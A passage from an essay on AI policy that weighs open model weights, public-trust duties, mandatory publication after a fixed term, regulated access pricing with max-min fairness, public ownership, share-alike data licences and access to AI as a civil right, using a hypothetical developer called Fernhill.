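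A company that can run K3.1 Pro on its own machines has some protection if a few American labs refuse to serve it. If only those labs held capable models, the public would also have to trust them with the power the models bring, and trust that no government would take control of them. Publishing the weights reduces these dangers but increases the danger from criminals. A legislature could reasonably accept more of one risk to reduce the other, but both risks vary by release, so it should compare each model with what is already available.

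### Could a trustee have to withhold a model?

Under the public trust doctrine, a state that trained its own model would normally have to keep it available to the public. Suppose Illinois trained a model on its court records and software, and testers found it unusually good at breaking into hospital computers. Publishing the weights would give a copy to every attacker as well as every resident.

Copying leaves the weights intact, so the trustee's duty to preserve a resource does not settle whether the trustee may publish them. The harm would instead fall on hospitals and their patients. But the trust exists to benefit the people, and a trustee who knowingly harmed them would have trouble showing that publication served a public purpose.

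Field's reasoning in *Illinois Central* gives a better argument for withholding weights. He objected that one legislature had given away its successors' power to decide how to use the harbour. Illinois could repeal that grant four years later, but no later legislature could reverse the publication of weights, so publication limits successors more than the railroad's grant did.

This argument justifies delaying publication, but not keeping the weights secret permanently. A harbour authority can close a channel while it clears a wreck, but it cannot reserve the channel for its own boats. Illinois could likewise withhold the weights, let residents use the model through a monitored service, and test it again each year to see whether hospitals had fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. Judges in states that take a "close look" at an agency's reasons could ask for the test results. Without such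 review, officials could withhold any embarrassing model by calling it dangerous.

The duty would not extend to Fernhill, which holds no public trust property. A legislature could still forbid Fernhill to publish a dangerous model, as it regulates other dangerous products, regardless of who owns the weights.

### Publication after a fixed term

A legislature might require Fernhill to publish its model after a fixed term because patents and copyrights also expire. Under the earlier estimate, Fernhill would have 16 to 32 months to recover its costs and reward its investors. Open models now trail closed ones by roughly three to ten months, depending on the test, so by the time Fernhill had to publish, the student could probably have downloaded a better open model.

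If Fernhill had to publish its weights before open developers released comparable models, it would recover less of its costs. A longer period of exclusivity would still be useful, because Moonshot or Amazon may stop publishing weights if revenue-sharing licences don't pay. A rule that weights become public after two years would then limit how far the public could fall behind.

The legislature could also ask developers for their training code and an account of their data, not only the weights. Almost no developer publishes these, and both would still interest researchers and authors years later. A blogger could check whether Fernhill had used her work if it released a two-year-old model with complete records, but not if it released a new model without them.

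The security objection would still apply when the term ended, so legislators could make publication the default and let a regulator postpone it on published evidence of a specific danger. Moonshot's rule about staying behind closed models is similar, but self-imposed.

### Access at a set price

If legislators required Fernhill to offer access on fair terms from its own servers, a regulator could set the price, as regulators do for some electricity companies. The price would have to cover chips, electricity and a share of the training cost. A price set too low would give Fernhill less reason to train the next model, and one set too high would make the duty useless. The regulator could check its estimate of running costs against what competing hosts charge for an open model.

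A set price does not create more chips, so Fernhill needs a rule for deciding who waits when requests exceed capacity. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a right of access to AI, suggests borrowing fairness rules from computer networking. One of them, max-min fairness, meets the smallest requests first and divides the remaining capacity equally among the larger ones.

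Suppose Fernhill has 100 hours of computing time, and a clinic asks for 10 hours, a school for 40 and an advertising agency for 80. Max-min fairness starts with an equal share of about 33 hours each. The clinic needs only 10, so the other two can have 45 each. The school takes its 40, and the agency gets the remaining 50. If Fernhill instead cut every request in the same proportion, the clinic would get about 8 hours and the agency about 62. Max-min fairness favours modest users, but it doesn't account for how important each request is, and a large user could get round it by opening several accounts.

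### Models that the public owns

A publicly owned model could let the public decide what the model should be for, which none of these rules would do. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI projects on six levels of "publicness", according to how open they are, whom they serve and who controls them. It puts Olmo on the fifth level because Olmo is fully open but its makers rely on commercial computers. It puts Spain's Alia on the sixth because its data, model and computing are all public. The paper recommends that governments ensure there is always at least one fully open model nearly as capable as the best private ones.

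Public ownership meets the claim to control better than publication does, because voters can replace the officials who set the model's rules. It can also meet the claim to consent if the agency trains only on licensed works, donated works and the public domain. The model would probably be weaker, at least at first, and a government would have to pay every year to keep it competitive. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code, which shows that a smaller version of the plan is possible.

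Ownership and openness are separate choices, however. A state could own a model and keep it secret, leaving the public with no better access than it has to Fernhill's. Officials might also use the model to promote the government's opinions, which is a good reason to publish the model's training records even if security requires withholding the weights.

### Share-alike terms for data

Some free software carries a copyleft licence, which lets anyone change the work but requires any modified version they distribute to keep the same terms. Wikipedia's text has a similar licence, called share-alike. Authors could in principle take the same approach and allow training on their writing on the condition that developers publish the resulting weights.

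This is the only arrangement that would both rest on consent and lead to access. But it binds Fernhill only if Fernhill needs permission to train, which it doesn't where fair use or the European exception applies. European authors could avoid that exception by opting out first and then offering their licence. American judges have also rejected the idea that a model is an adaptation of everything in its training data, so a licence that covers adaptations may not cover the weights.

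Two practical problems would remain even if the law changed. First, licences can conflict, because a model trained on two collections might have to carry two different sets of terms. Second, a company could avoid sharing its changes to a model by hosting it. The most common copyleft software licence requires a company to share its changes to a program only if it distributes the program. Fernhill could likewise improve a share-alike model and sell access to it without distributing the file. To prevent this, an author would need a licence that also covers hosted services.

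Share-alike terms work best for data that people create together, under conditions they agree on beforehand. Not every community would choose openness. The Māori licence that Mozilla describes is meant to keep recordings with the communities that gave them, whereas a share-alike licence would let anyone build on them.

### Access to AI as a civil right

Crowcroft and colleagues want the law to recognise access to AI as an "intergenerational civil right". They argue that developers train models mostly on knowledge that the public produced, so access to what the models can do should not depend on wealth. They point out that patents and copyrights expire because knowledge ultimately belongs to the public, and that libraries lend books to rich and poor alike. They also want to limit energy use, so that wide access today does not harm people in future.

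The argument about energy is weaker than it looks because its estimate that phones could generate 88 billion AI requests per second assumes that 1.47 billion people each send 60 a second at the same moment. Real demand will be far lower, but chips and electricity are still scarce enough to need some rule for sharing them.

The argument from public knowledge also supports less than its proponents claim. A textbook author draws on centuries of other people's discoveries and may still charge for the book. Libraries respect that right by buying the copies they lend. By the same reasoning, the state would owe people access to AI and would buy it from Fernhill or from a company that hosts an open model. At Ergo's prices, access would cost $50.40 a year for each person who used a model as much as the student does. The $500 million from a 5 per cent levy on Fernhill would cover about 9.9 million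 people, and Fernhill would not have to publish anything.
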